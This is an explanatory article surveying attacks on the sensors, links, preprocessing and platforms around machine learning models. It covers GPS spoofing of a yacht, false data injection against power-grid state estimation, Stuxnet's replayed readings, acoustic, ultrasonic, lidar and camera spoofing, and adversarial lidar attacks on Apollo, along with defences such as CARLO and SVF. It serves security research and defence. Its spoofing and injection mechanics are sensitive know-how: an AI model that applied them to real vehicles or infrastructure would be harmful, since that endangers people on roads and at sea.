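# Attacks on the sensors, networks and platforms around machine learning models

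## How a sound model can be made to fail from outside

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In a working product, it depends on many other parts. The obstacle detector in a self-driving car, for example, receives data from cameras and laser scanners over cables, after other software has trimmed and rescaled it. The detector shares a computer with other programs, and more software stands between its output and the brakes. An attacker who controls any of these other parts can make the car behave dangerously without changing the detector. Drones, ground robots and the servers on which companies run their models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The literature on sensor attacks alone is already large. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on autonomous vehicles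 and drones in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey).

A *learned component* is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training, such as that detector. A model is *intact* when the attacker has not altered its weights (the numbers that training produces), code or training data.

### From the street to the brakes

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes the three large modules that driving software usually has. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, planning picks a safe course, and control issues the steering, throttle and brake commands. Each module relies on correct output from the one before it, so an early error can affect the brake commands. If perception misses a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead, for example, the car may not brake.

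A finer division is more useful for security. The data about the pedestrian pass through a sensor, a link to the computer, preprocessing, sometimes a store of prepared values, the serving software that runs the model, the model, the model's output and an actuator, the part that physically moves something. An attacker can change something at each of these steps except the model.

The sensor comes first, and what an attacker can do to it depends on how it measures. A lidar fires short laser pulses in many directions and times each echo:

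distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

The calculation halves the distance because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of travel time corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance to the object. The echo from the pedestrian at 40 metres takes about 267 nanoseconds. A return that arrives 100 nanoseconds early places a point 15 metres too close, at 25 metres. The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions, and the set of 3D points it reports for each scan is called a *point cloud*.

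That equation does not identify where the light came from. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) explains that a basic lidar cannot distinguish a real echo from any other light that arrives while the receiver is open. This allows *spoofing*, which is feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, and *jamming*, which is overwhelming it with noise so that it cannot measure. An *injection attack* makes a non-existent object appear in the data, while a *removal attack* makes a real one disappear.

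A camera's lens focuses light onto an image sensor, which records the light but not its travel time. A chip called an image signal processor turns the sensor's output into a picture. Each pixel records a single colour, and the processor fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security in vehicles, points out that the sensor responds to anything that emits or reflects light, which includes a picture on a screen. Most car cameras read their pixels line by line, so each row of the image captures a slightly different moment, and a light that flickers at the right rate can leave stripes across the picture.

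The third sensor is the receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of transmission. The receiver subtracts that time from the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. An error of 100 nanoseconds in one satellite's signal shifts that distance by 30 metres. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. An attacker who transmits forged satellite signals can change the position the receiver computes, the time, or both. The vehicle uses that position for *localisation*, its estimate of where it is and which way it faces.

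Even if all three sensors measure correctly, their data still have to reach the computer over a cable or a network, and an attacker with access to that link could alter them, delay them or replay an old recording of an empty road. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the learned components of driving systems, lists malicious software that modifies sensor data before any model receives them as a cyber-layer attack, meaning one that needs access to the inside of the system.

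An attacker can fool a sound image model by exploiting the preprocessing step that resizes its input. Many image models accept only small pictures of a fixed size, so a program first shrinks each picture from the camera or user. Scaling programs give some pixels more weight than others. An attacker who knows which pixels matter most can alter just those, so that the large picture looks unchanged to a person but the small one shows something else. In the example from *Decamouflage* (2020), a person sees a sheep and the model receives a wolf. The attack does not depend on the model's training or design, because the shrunken picture is what *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) calls "a perfect image of the target class". The defense does not depend on the model either. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which smooths the picture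 during resizing, completely removed the attack in its tests and slowed processing by a couple of per cent.

Some models also read values that another program prepared earlier. A bank's fraud detector might look up a customer's usual spending in a *feature store*, a database of prepared input values that a model reads in training and in use. The closest equivalent in a self-driving car is the detailed stored map it uses to work out its position. Someone who edits the stored record changes the model's input without touching the live data. If the developers later retrain the model from the same store, the edit also enters the training data, and the model itself is then compromised.

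*Serving infrastructure* is the software and machines that load a model, pass it requests and return its outputs. An attacker who controls it could change the model's input, replace its output or load a different model. In a car, delaying a correct detection would be enough to cause a failure, since a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about seven metres in half a second.

An attacker can also intervene after the model, at its output or at the actuator. For a camera image, the output is typically a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Shen and colleagues name two widely used driving systems, Autoware and older versions of Apollo, that pass such results between programs through the Robot Operating System, a messaging framework. They note that an attacker who takes over one of those programs can modify the messages. The detector could then report a pedestrian at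 40 metres while the planner receives an empty road. The brake command could be altered in the same way.

Researchers have studied some parts of this path more than others. In the attack papers that Shen and colleagues collected, nearly all from 2017 to 2021, 63.0% of the attacks altered the physical surroundings and 27.8% targeted a sensor. Only six, or 11.1%, relied on access to the system's internals or its development. These differences reflect what was convenient to study more than where real attackers would go.

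### Attack, hazard and harm

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) includes a case that illustrates the difference between an attack, a hazard and a harm, which people often confuse. Someone places a mirror at the roadside, angled to deflect the lidar's beams before they reach a traffic cone that warns of damaged road, and the car's software treats the lane as clear. Placing the mirror is the *attack*. A *hazard* is a system state that, in bad conditions, leads to harm, and here it is the car driving towards damaged road with no obstacle registered. The *harm* is the crash, which may not happen, because the car may turn off first or a safety driver may brake. The same hazard could arise without an attacker, for example from a badly parked glass van.

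Zhang and colleagues use a graph to show how an attack leads to harm. The attack causes an error in one component, that error causes others, and the last causes a physical consequence, with each step happening only if a condition is met. They work through a lidar attack that fabricates a vehicle ahead. The phantom has to be close to cause hard braking directly, and spoofing an object within five metres of a modern lidar remains difficult, so attackers often can't do this. But a phantom at medium range may still make the car brake. If it moves steadily over many scans, the software that predicts other vehicles' paths may, while working correctly, extend its motion into the car's own lane, and the planner then brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

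Errors can also have no effect on the vehicle's driving. Shen and colleagues note that a detector may miss an object that is still too far away to matter for emergency braking, or the tracking software may make up for the detector's lapse. To find out whether an attack affects driving, researchers need a *closed-loop test*, in which the attacked system's own decisions drive a real or simulated vehicle. Only 16 of the 63 attack and defence evaluations in the survey by Shen and colleagues measured effects on driving. The team then built a test platform and ran attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector alone often contradicted the results for the car. A high success rate against a detector, the figure most of these papers report, is therefore weak evidence of danger on the road.

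### Would a perfect model also go wrong?

When a system fails under attack, the fault may lie outside the model, even though the model produced the wrong answer. In most cases, we can tell by asking whether a perfect model would also go wrong given the same input. If it would, the fault lies outside the model.

Yahia and colleagues used mirrors both to hide objects from a lidar and to create false ones. A laser pulse that strikes a mirror continues to some real surface and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates distance as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the surface along the beam's original direction, at the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the surface. With a mirror 10 metres away and a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the lidar reports something solid at 15 metres, where there may be only air. Every echo is genuine and the lidar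 is working correctly. On a real test vehicle running the full Autoware software, these phantoms led to false emergency braking. Even a perfect detector would have reported an obstacle, because the point cloud contained one.

Most research on attacks against machine learning concerns attacks that exploit or create faults in the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the main types. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has modified to exploit the model's errors, so that the model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In *data poisoning* the attacker controls part of the training data, and in *model poisoning* the attacker controls the model and its weights. The table compares these attacks with the cases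 above.

| What the attacker changes | Is the model intact? | Would a perfect model go wrong on the same input? |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror by the road creates a phantom | Yes | Yes |
| An image turns into another when software shrinks it | Yes | Yes |
| An input tuned to the model's own errors | Yes | No |
| Part of the training data | No | No |
| The model's weights | No | No |
| The brake command, after a correct detection | Yes | No, and neither did the real one |

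Adversarial examples leave the model untouched but exploit a defect in it, so an intact model does not prove that the fault lies elsewhere. Where the fault lies also affects the repair. More training may help a detector that a few stickers can fool, but if a reflection matches a real object point for point, no amount of training on point clouds will enable a detector to recognise that the solid object at 15 metres is a reflection. The question has to be worded differently for the last row, because the model there was right and the damage came afterwards.

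A perfect model is one that draws the best conclusion its input supports. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), a jammed point cloud is close to random noise, with no structure left from which to recover the scene. Even a perfect model could not find a pedestrian in it, but it could recognise that the data were worthless and stop the car. A system that keeps driving therefore has a fault of its own, in addition to the jammed sensor. How much a perfect model could recover also depends on which data count as its input. The paper's method tries to rebuild the scene from the full waveform of the returning light, which holds more information than the finished points. A model with a camera as well as a lidar has more information still.

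Some attacks exploit weaknesses in both the sensor and the model. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) spoofed lidar points and tuned their arrangement, as in an adversarial example, to fool a particular detector. The false points are a sensor fault, but there may be far too few of them to make a convincing car, and a perfect model would not report one. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) similarly uses flickering light and the camera's line-by-line readout to lay stripes over a traffic sign, which the sign recogniser then misreads. Zhang and colleagues split such attacks into a physical attack that corrupts the reading and an adversarial one that exploits a learned component to amplify the error. This seems right, because a defender can address either part, and fixing one may be enough to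 stop the attack.

### Threat catalogues

To identify these attacks, engineering teams usually start from a *threat catalogue*, a published list of attack techniques. Examples include MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, and Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. NIST's document can also serve as a catalogue because it numbers each type of attack. For example, evasion, the use of adversarial examples against a finished model, is NISTAML.022.

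An analyst who uses a catalogue of attacks as a checklist first draws the system's parts and the data that flow between them. For each entry, the analyst asks whether an attacker could carry out that attack on the system, then records either the defence or the reason the entry does not apply. This saves the analyst from having to think up every attack, but it does not prompt anyone to consider attacks missing from the catalogue.

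Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many AI systems are also open to more traditional attacks, including attacks on the platforms that run them, but leave those to general cybersecurity taxonomies. This division is sensible as long as the general taxonomies cover those attacks and the same analyst consults both kinds of taxonomy.

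## Up to 2018: false signals in navigation, industrial control and the first car tests

The methods for attacking the systems around machine learning models predate the models they now threaten. By 2013 researchers had led a ship off course with a false GPS signal and worked out how to feed a power grid's control centre false readings that pass its checks. Neither attack relied on machine learning. From 2015 other groups tried similar methods on the sensors of drones and cars.

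### Capturing a GPS receiver

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are very faint when they reach the ground and a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that military GPS signals are unpredictable by design, whereas civil signals are unencrypted, follow a public format and carry no authentication to prove that they came from a satellite. The data message in each civil signal is also highly predictable, so an attacker can prepare a copy in advance.

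The crudest GPS spoofing attack uses a signal simulator, a laboratory instrument for testing receivers, with an amplifier and an antenna. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States demonstrated it in 2002. *GPS Spoofing* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a tester who had spoofed GPS from as far as 4,586 feet (about 1.4 kilometres). But a simulator's signals are not synchronized with the real ones, so the receiver may lose track of the satellites or its clock may jump, and either could reveal the attack.

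Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, describe a portable spoofer that avoids the jump by exploiting the way a receiver tracks a satellite. Each satellite repeats a known code, and the receiver shifts its own copy of that code in time to find the best match, which gives the signal's arrival time. The receiver then keeps comparing the match slightly before and slightly after that point, and adjusts its timing to stay on the best match.

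The spoofer receives signals from the real satellites and calculates its own position and time, which are nearly the same as those of a target receiver beside it. It then transmits a weak copy of each satellite's signal, timed to arrive with the original. As the spoofer gradually raises the power, the receiver begins to follow the peak of the copy. The spoofer can then shift the timing of the copies, and the receiver's timing shifts with them. The real signals still reach the antenna, but the receiver no longer tracks them.

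For example, the spoofer can move the apparent position 30 metres east by making the signal from a satellite low in the east arrive 100 nanoseconds early and the signal from one low in the west arrive 100 nanoseconds late. It does not change the timing of the signal from a satellite directly overhead. The measured distances are then all consistent with the same wrong position.

US rules forbid unlicensed transmission in the GPS band, so the team tested the spoofer on recorded data. They digitally mixed counterfeit signals into a recording of six satellites and fed the result to a receiver. In the example they illustrate, capturing the receiver's tracking took about 30 seconds. The hardware cost about $1,500. The test did not address the problem of getting well-timed signals to a distant antenna. The Texas laboratory later reported in GPS World that no civil receiver tested there had resisted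 this kind of attack, but those tests also used cables or shielded enclosures.

### The yacht trial

Public tests outside the laboratory began in 2012, when Humphreys and several students used false GPS signals to take over a drone. The University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* describes this as the first such capture in public. In June 2013 Bhatti and Humphreys tried the method on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. Interference Technology places the trial about 30 miles off the Italian coast.

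The spoofer, which was on board, received the real signals through an antenna on the aft deck and transmitted false ones forward to the ship's own antennas above the bridge. The team began by making the yacht's apparent position drift sideways at half a metre per second, as if an ocean current were pushing it. The ship appeared to be leaving its planned line, so the captain steered back. On the display the yacht stayed within 200 metres of that line, while the real yacht moved away from it in the direction opposite to the false drift. At the ship's speed of about 15 knots, this drift corresponds to a heading change of less than four degrees and adds up to 200 metres in about seven minutes.

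At 200 metres the team increased the drift to two metres per second. At 700 metres they stopped the drift, which left the yacht running parallel to its planned course. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* adds that the course changes were too subtle for the captain and crew to detect, even though they knew about the test in advance.

Bhatti and Humphreys then ran the recorded data through their own detector. It compares the GPS position with dead reckoning, an estimate from the ship's heading and speed, and raises an alarm when wind and current could not plausibly explain the difference. The detector missed the gentle stage. In four of five runs, which differed only in the time of the first check, it raised the alarm during the faster stage before the error reached 700 metres. The ship's speed log was not working, so they had to assume a constant speed. Even so, they doubted that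 any detector using the navigation sensors common on ships could catch a subtle attack in time.

In June 1995 another ship, the cruise liner Royal Majesty, had gone off course in a similar way after the cable to its GPS antenna came loose soon after it left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, and the crew and autopilot kept relying on its position until the ship was 31 kilometres off course and ran aground near Nantucket. Afterwards the industry introduced clearer warnings of a lost signal and made spare GPS units standard. Neither measure helps against spoofing, because the receiver never loses its signal and the false signal captures the spare unit too. However, there were no confirmed reports of malicious GPS spoofing when Bhatti and Humphreys wrote.

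### False readings that agree with one another

The yacht's false position went unnoticed because it fitted everything else the crew could easily check. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to calculate errors with this property for a power grid. The grid's control centre collects readings from meters across the network and uses them to estimate the state of the whole grid, such as the voltage angle at each junction. A simplified model relates the two:

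z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x the list of unknown state values and e the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that converts a state into the readings it should produce. It depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, z. To catch faulty meters, it then calculates the readings that x̂ would produce, Hx̂, and compares them with the real ones. If the size of the difference, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

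Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by some amount c, and adds the errors a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the difference becomes:

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The added error cancels out. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass it too, however large c is.

For example, if two meters measure the same power line, x is a single number and H is a pair of ones. If the meters read 100 and 102 megawatts, the best estimate is 101. Each reading is 1 away from it, so the size of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. If an attacker adds 20 to the first meter only, the readings are 120 and 102, the estimate is 111 and the difference grows to about 12.7, which should set off an alarm. If the attacker adds 20 to both, the readings are 120 and 122, the estimate is 121 and the difference is 1.4 again. The operators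 now overestimate the load by 20 megawatts, and comparing the meters doesn't reveal the error because both are wrong by the same amount.

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids, the largest with 1,122 meters. An attacker who could choose which meters to alter usually needed ten or fewer to shift one chosen state value and leave all the others unchanged. An attacker with access only to a random set of meters would need far more. On the two largest grids, such an attacker had to control roughly 70% of the meters before the chance of shifting a chosen value passed 60%, even if the other values were free to change.

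The algebra is exact for this model, but the model is only a linear approximation of how power flows, and the algebra does not show how hard a real attack would be. The attacker must know H and change the readings before the software uses them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a grid's configuration is generally hard to obtain.

GPS spoofing has nearly the same structure. A receiver that picks up more than four satellites can check whether their distances agree. For small shifts, those distances also depend linearly on the receiver's position and clock error, so a spoofer that adjusts every signal to fit one false position in effect adds an error of the form Hc. In both cases, extra measurements help only if the attacker cannot change them to match the rest. In the example, protecting just one of the two meters would defeat the attack.

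Stuxnet, the best-known real attack of this kind, used a simpler method. This malicious program, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the security analyst Ralph Langner, who studied its code, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators and the alarm software while it closed valves to build up pressure in the centrifuges.

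An attacker can replay recorded readings without knowing H. The readings came from the real plant, so they are consistent with one another, and only their timing is false. A check for consistency within one set of readings will therefore pass them. Operators might still notice the replay if they changed something in the plant and the readings did not reflect the change. Unlike GPS spoofing, a replay requires access to the inside of the control system.

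### Sound against motion and parking sensors

In the earliest of the vehicle tests, in 2015, Son and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, used sound to crash a flying drone. Drones measure rotation with a gyroscope, a chip that contains a tiny vibrating mass. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency can disturb it, as a keynote at the security conference TROOPERS (2019) explained. The chip then gives a false rotation reading, and the flight software tries to correct for a rotation that is not happening. The team had mounted a small speaker on the drone itself, about 10 centimetres from the gyroscope, so the test did not show that someone on the ground could do the same.

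In 2017 Trippel and colleagues at the University of Michigan used sound to control the output of accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. An accelerometer samples the movement of its internal mass at regular intervals. If sound shakes the mass in step with the sampling, each sample is taken at the same point in the swing, and a rapid vibration registers as steady acceleration. The team added false steps to a fitness tracker and steered a toy car by playing sound through the phone that controlled it. These attacks also worked at very short range.

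Parking sensors time the echo of an ultrasonic pulse, much as a lidar times light. In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Yan, Xu and Liu tried to jam these sensors with continuous ultrasound, first on eight standalone sensors and then on cars from Tesla, Audi, Volkswagen and Ford. Some of the standalone sensors registered the noise as an echo and reported an obstacle right in front of them. Others handled it as background noise and raised their detection threshold, so they missed the real echo and reported nothing. A car with the first design would probably stop, while one with the second might drive into a pedestrian. In the tests on cars, the sensors no longer detected the obstacle and no warning sounded. The jamming worked on the parking display of a Tesla Model S from 10 metres away.

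The team also jammed the Model S while it was parking itself, and it drove into the obstacle. Because this was a closed-loop test on a production car, it is the strongest evidence from these years that a sensor attack could cause a collision. The range was much shorter, however, at 20 centimetres with a cheap circuit board and one metre with a laboratory signal generator. False echoes were harder to produce than noise because they had to arrive within a short listening period that came at irregular intervals. The team sent pulses every few milliseconds, which made the distance readings jump or show a nonexistent obstacle.

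They also tested the car's radar, using laboratory equipment on a stationary cart. Jamming made an already detected object disappear from the Autopilot display, and spoofing changed the object's measured distance. Blinding the camera had less effect; the car switched off Autopilot and returned control to the driver, according to Futurism's *Tesla Hacked*. Xu, who led the research, said only highly motivated attackers with a budget could carry out such attacks.

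### Light against cameras and lidars

In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues reported the first of these tests on a car camera and a lidar in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. They tested the sensors indoors on a bench. They aimed lights at a driver-assistance camera from half a metre to two metres away and recorded how the picture changed. A laser pointer washed out part of the picture, and the camera's automatic exposure did not recover. A panel of infrared lights half a metre away in the dark blinded the camera for 5.3 seconds, including 0.3 seconds of recovery after the lights went off.

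The team then showed the camera dashcam footage on a tablet and simulated a speed of 130 kilometres an hour. With the laser on, the camera no longer reported the vehicle ahead. The camera's processing steps are not public, so it is unclear whether it contained a learned detector. Even a perfect detector might have missed the vehicle, because the laser had removed information from the picture.

For the lidar test, Petit and colleagues placed the sensor one metre from a wall. Their equipment detected the lidar's outgoing pulse, waited and sent back a pulse of its own. A longer wait made the false object appear further away. They produced copies of the wall at about 40, 50 and 70 metres, but could not make a false object appear closer than 20 metres because their circuits took too long to respond. They did not test how far away the attacker could be. They expected similar results outdoors, but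 warned that it would be harder to aim at a moving car and to catch the lidar's narrow pulses from a distance.

This lidar's built-in tracking software labelled the false walls "Unknown big" and sometimes "Car", although the team had copied a wall and had not tried to imitate a car. Of these tests, this one came closest to showing how a recognition system responds to false objects. But the software also gave one of the walls three identities in under half a second, and the manufacturer had not documented how the software chose its labels.

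Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Illusion and Dazzle*, overcame the limit on distance with a different lidar. A lidar fires its pulses at regular intervals, so a device that has detected one pulse can predict when the next will leave. It can then time its own light to reach the lidar after that next pulse leaves but before a genuine echo could return from the device's position. With the device 12 metres away, false points appeared between it and the lidar. The team produced at most ten points at once, spread over an angle of about two degrees.

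They also shone a steady light at the lidar. A weak light scattered false points across about 20 degrees of the scan. A strong one blinded the lidar completely in one direction, erasing any real objects there. When the strong light struck at an angle, false points appeared in a different direction from the light, probably because the lidar's curved glass cover bent or reflected it. An attacker in the next lane might use this to place false points directly ahead of a car.

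Shin and colleagues argued that even ten points were dangerous. At 55 metres, two degrees is about 1.9 metres, nearly the width of a car, and 55 metres is also the braking distance at 60 miles an hour. A self-driving car would therefore have to brake before it could check whether the points were real. The argument depends on the driving software treating ten points as an obstacle, which the team could not test because the lidar's manufacturer supplied no recognition software. Petit and colleagues likewise could not test their belief that the automated cars of the time would fail to detect malicious input, because they had no complete driving system.

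In a car with learned perception, the false points would first reach a detector trained on scans of real vehicles. The lidar that Shin and colleagues used would collect hundreds of points from a real car ten metres ahead. No test up to 2018 measured whether a learned detector would classify ten false points as a car, or whether an attacker could arrange them to cause that error.

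## 2019 to 2021: false lidar and camera signals against learned perception

By 2018 researchers could add false points to a lidar scan and wash out a camera's image, but they judged these attacks by their effect on the sensor's data. From 2019 they began to judge attacks by the output of the neural networks that most car and pedestrian detectors use. An attack now succeeded if the network detected a car that was not there or missed one that was. A false signal no longer had to resemble a real object closely, as long as the network classified it as one. But even an obvious change to the raw data failed if it did not affect the network's output.

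### Sixty points against Apollo

Cao, Xiao and colleagues carried out the first lidar study of this kind in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). They targeted Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and tried to make it report a nonexistent obstacle about five metres in front of the car, close enough to change its driving immediately.

They began with Shin and colleagues' spoofing method, which predicts when the lidar will send its next pulse. By firing faster and focusing the beam, they raised the number of false points from 10 to about 100, and about 60 of those appeared reliably. The points covered all 16 of the lidar's vertical angles but only 8 degrees horizontally. A real car that close would fill a much wider angle and return many times more points.

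The team made these measurements indoors on a real lidar. They then merged the false points into scans that Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the result. At first, they replayed the original patterns, moved them to 100 different angles around the car, and tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each, but Apollo reported no false obstacles.

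To do better, they had to account for how Apollo processes a scan. The software removes points off the road and divides the remaining area, seen from above, into a 512 by 512 grid. It summarises each cell in eight numbers, such as the count of points and the greatest height. The network uses these numbers to calculate the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle ("objectness") and a confidence score ("positiveness"). Ordinary code then joins cells with an objectness above 0.5 into clusters and keeps only those whose average positiveness exceeds 0.1.

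The attacker therefore needs to raise two numbers at one place on the grid. Cao and colleagues expressed this as a quantity to minimise:

loss = Σ w × (1 − objectness × positiveness)

The sum runs over all cells, and the weight w is largest at the spot where the attacker wants the obstacle. If a cell there has an objectness of 0.2 and a positiveness of 0.1, the part in brackets is 0.98. If the two numbers rise to 0.8 and 0.5, it falls to 0.6.

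An optimisation program searched for the false points that gave the lowest loss. Because the spoofer could not place each point freely, the program took a recorded pattern and adjusted only its angle, distance and height. The program also needed the network's weights, which the team had because Apollo is public.

Small irregularities in the loss often stopped the search before it reached a good solution. Starting it from many combinations of angle and distance raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3% across attacks with different numbers of points. With 60 points, the attack succeeded in about 75% of cases on 300 recorded scans. The timing did not have to be exact, because points that worked on one scan also worked, on average, on more than 75% of the scans from the next 1.5 seconds.

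The grid partly explains this, because it discards most of the information about height. In one successful attack, Apollo's software turned 20 false points into an obstacle of 283 points by including reflections from the road surface.

The team then fed the altered scans to Apollo's simulator to test how they would affect driving. In one scenario, the phantom made a moving car drop from 43 kilometres an hour to zero within a second, a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than most cars can brake. The simulator has no physics engine and assumes that the car follows the planner's commands exactly, so the result is evidence that the planner would command a stop, not that a real car would stop that quickly. In the other scenario, a car waiting at a red light stayed put after the light turned green. Apollo steers around a stationary obstacle only if it has enough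 room, 15 metres by default, and the phantom was closer than that.

Cao and colleagues did not aim the spoofer at a lidar on a moving car, which they acknowledged as the main gap. Lidar hardware has since changed, and some newer lidars block this kind of injection.

The untuned patterns failed, so 60 false points were not enough to fool every observer of the scan. This confirms that the attack needed the network's own errors as well as the spoofed signal.

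### Cars with most of their points missing

A real car just ahead returns around 2,000 lidar points, according to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, so it was unclear why a detector would accept 60 points as a car.

They noticed that a real car can return very few points when it is partly hidden or far away. A lidar fires its beams at fixed angles, so the number that strike an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres would return only about 80 at 30 metres. A detector has to recognise such cars to be useful, and its training data contain many of them.

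A real car close to the lidar with nothing in front of it cannot appear as only a few points. To test whether detectors had learned this, Sun and colleagues took 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones from KITTI, a standard collection of recorded driving data. They moved each car's points to between 5 and 8 metres in front of the lidar, with nothing in between. Three detectors of different designs (a later version of Apollo's, PointPillars and PointRCNN) detected every moved car, and their confidence scores barely changed.

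The detectors' designs explain this. A network learns to infer a whole car from its visible part, but it mostly combines information from points that are close together. The truck that hides a car may be many metres in front of it, so the network learns to recognise the visible fragment of the car without using the points from the truck. Detectors also process a shape in much the same way wherever it appears, which normally helps them generalise.

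An attacker who knows this does not need the network's weights. Sun and colleagues took fragments of hidden cars from recordings, or generated them from a 3D model of a car, and inserted them into about 15,000 recorded scans. When they inserted more than 60 points, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three detectors. One fragment that fooled all three had 38 points. The team also used the earlier method to make 20 patterns that fooled Apollo, but none worked on either of the other detectors.

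PointPillars and PointRCNN became easier to fool as they grew more accurate during training. Adding labelled examples of the attack to the training data lowered its success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. But it also reduced accuracy on the real cars that were hardest to detect by more than 10 percentage points, presumably because the detectors had begun to reject real cars that appeared only as fragments.

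Nearly all of these results come from inserting points into recordings by computer. The team's spoofer could now place up to 200 points on a real lidar, but with a precision of only about 10 centimetres, and they produced just two finely controlled patterns. Merged into the KITTI recordings, those patterns succeeded 87.7% of the time on Apollo, 98.1% on PointPillars and 74.9% on PointRCNN. This supports the claim that a physical spoofer can make suitable fragments, but does not show that one could do so from the roadside as a car drives past.

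### Checking for beams that pass through

Defenders can use the same physics to detect phantom objects. If a beam returns from a wall 20 metres away, everything along its path up to the wall must be empty. A real car blocks most of the beams that reach it, so little of the space it occupies will register as empty, whereas a phantom made of 60 points blocks almost no beams and its space will register as mostly empty.

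Sun and colleagues built this into a program called CARLO, which checks each car that a detector reports. It divides the box around the reported car into small cells and calculates:

f = number of cells known to be empty / number of cells in the box

For real cars f was low and for phantoms it was high, with no overlap between the two groups in the team's data. The calculation took about 100 milliseconds per car, however, which is too slow for traffic. CARLO therefore starts with a quicker test:

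g = points behind the box / all points in the directions the box covers

Suppose 2,000 beams point towards the box and all return. If 60 produce false points inside it and the other 1,940 hit things behind it, g is 0.97. With a real car, only the few beams that pass through windows or just miss the bodywork would hit things behind the box. CARLO uses the quick test to decide the clear cases and calculates f only for the doubtful ones, which reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

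CARLO reduced the average success rate of the attack to 5.5%, and it worked at least as well against the optimised patterns of Cao and colleagues. About 0.5% of the cars it rejected were real, all of them at least 40 metres away. It also removed some ordinary false detections, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle.

The other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector. It first arranges the points as they appear from the lidar's position, like a picture. In this view a hidden car and the object in front of it are next to each other, and the gaps in a phantom are easy to see. One network scores each point for how likely it is to belong to a vehicle, and a second uses the scores to detect cars in three dimensions. SVF cut the attacks' average success rate to 2.3%. It requires retraining, and accuracy on cars that were moderately difficult to detect fell by two to three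 percentage points. Two earlier designs that combined the same views were no safer than an ordinary detector, because they relied mainly on the three-dimensional view.

The team also designed attacks to defeat CARLO and SVF, and both defences withstood them. But those attacks could only rotate or shift a whole pattern of points, so they were a fairly weak test. An attacker who could shape the pattern more freely might do better.

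These defences also show that the fault lay with the detection model. CARLO uses the same scan as the detector and can usually tell that the car is false, so the scan must contain enough information for a perfect model to reject it. With a more powerful spoofer, the fault would lie with the sensor. Sun and colleagues estimate that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 well-placed points, no model could distinguish the result from a real car, and emergency braking would be the safer response.

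### Pictures of obstacles

Attacks on cameras could be much simpler. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed cars flat pictures of people and road signs, which they called phantoms. Advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) warn a driver, brake or steer. The researchers tested two commercial systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X.

On a closed road, the team projected an image of a pedestrian in front of a Model X travelling on cruise control at 18 miles an hour. The car braked to 14 miles an hour, even though its forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have measured a solid person there.

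The team then measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still affect the car. They projected a stop sign onto a screen two metres in front of the car, for periods from 41 milliseconds (a single frame of the video) to one second. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. In the last test, a television in the road stood in for a digital billboard. When it played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second, Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car.

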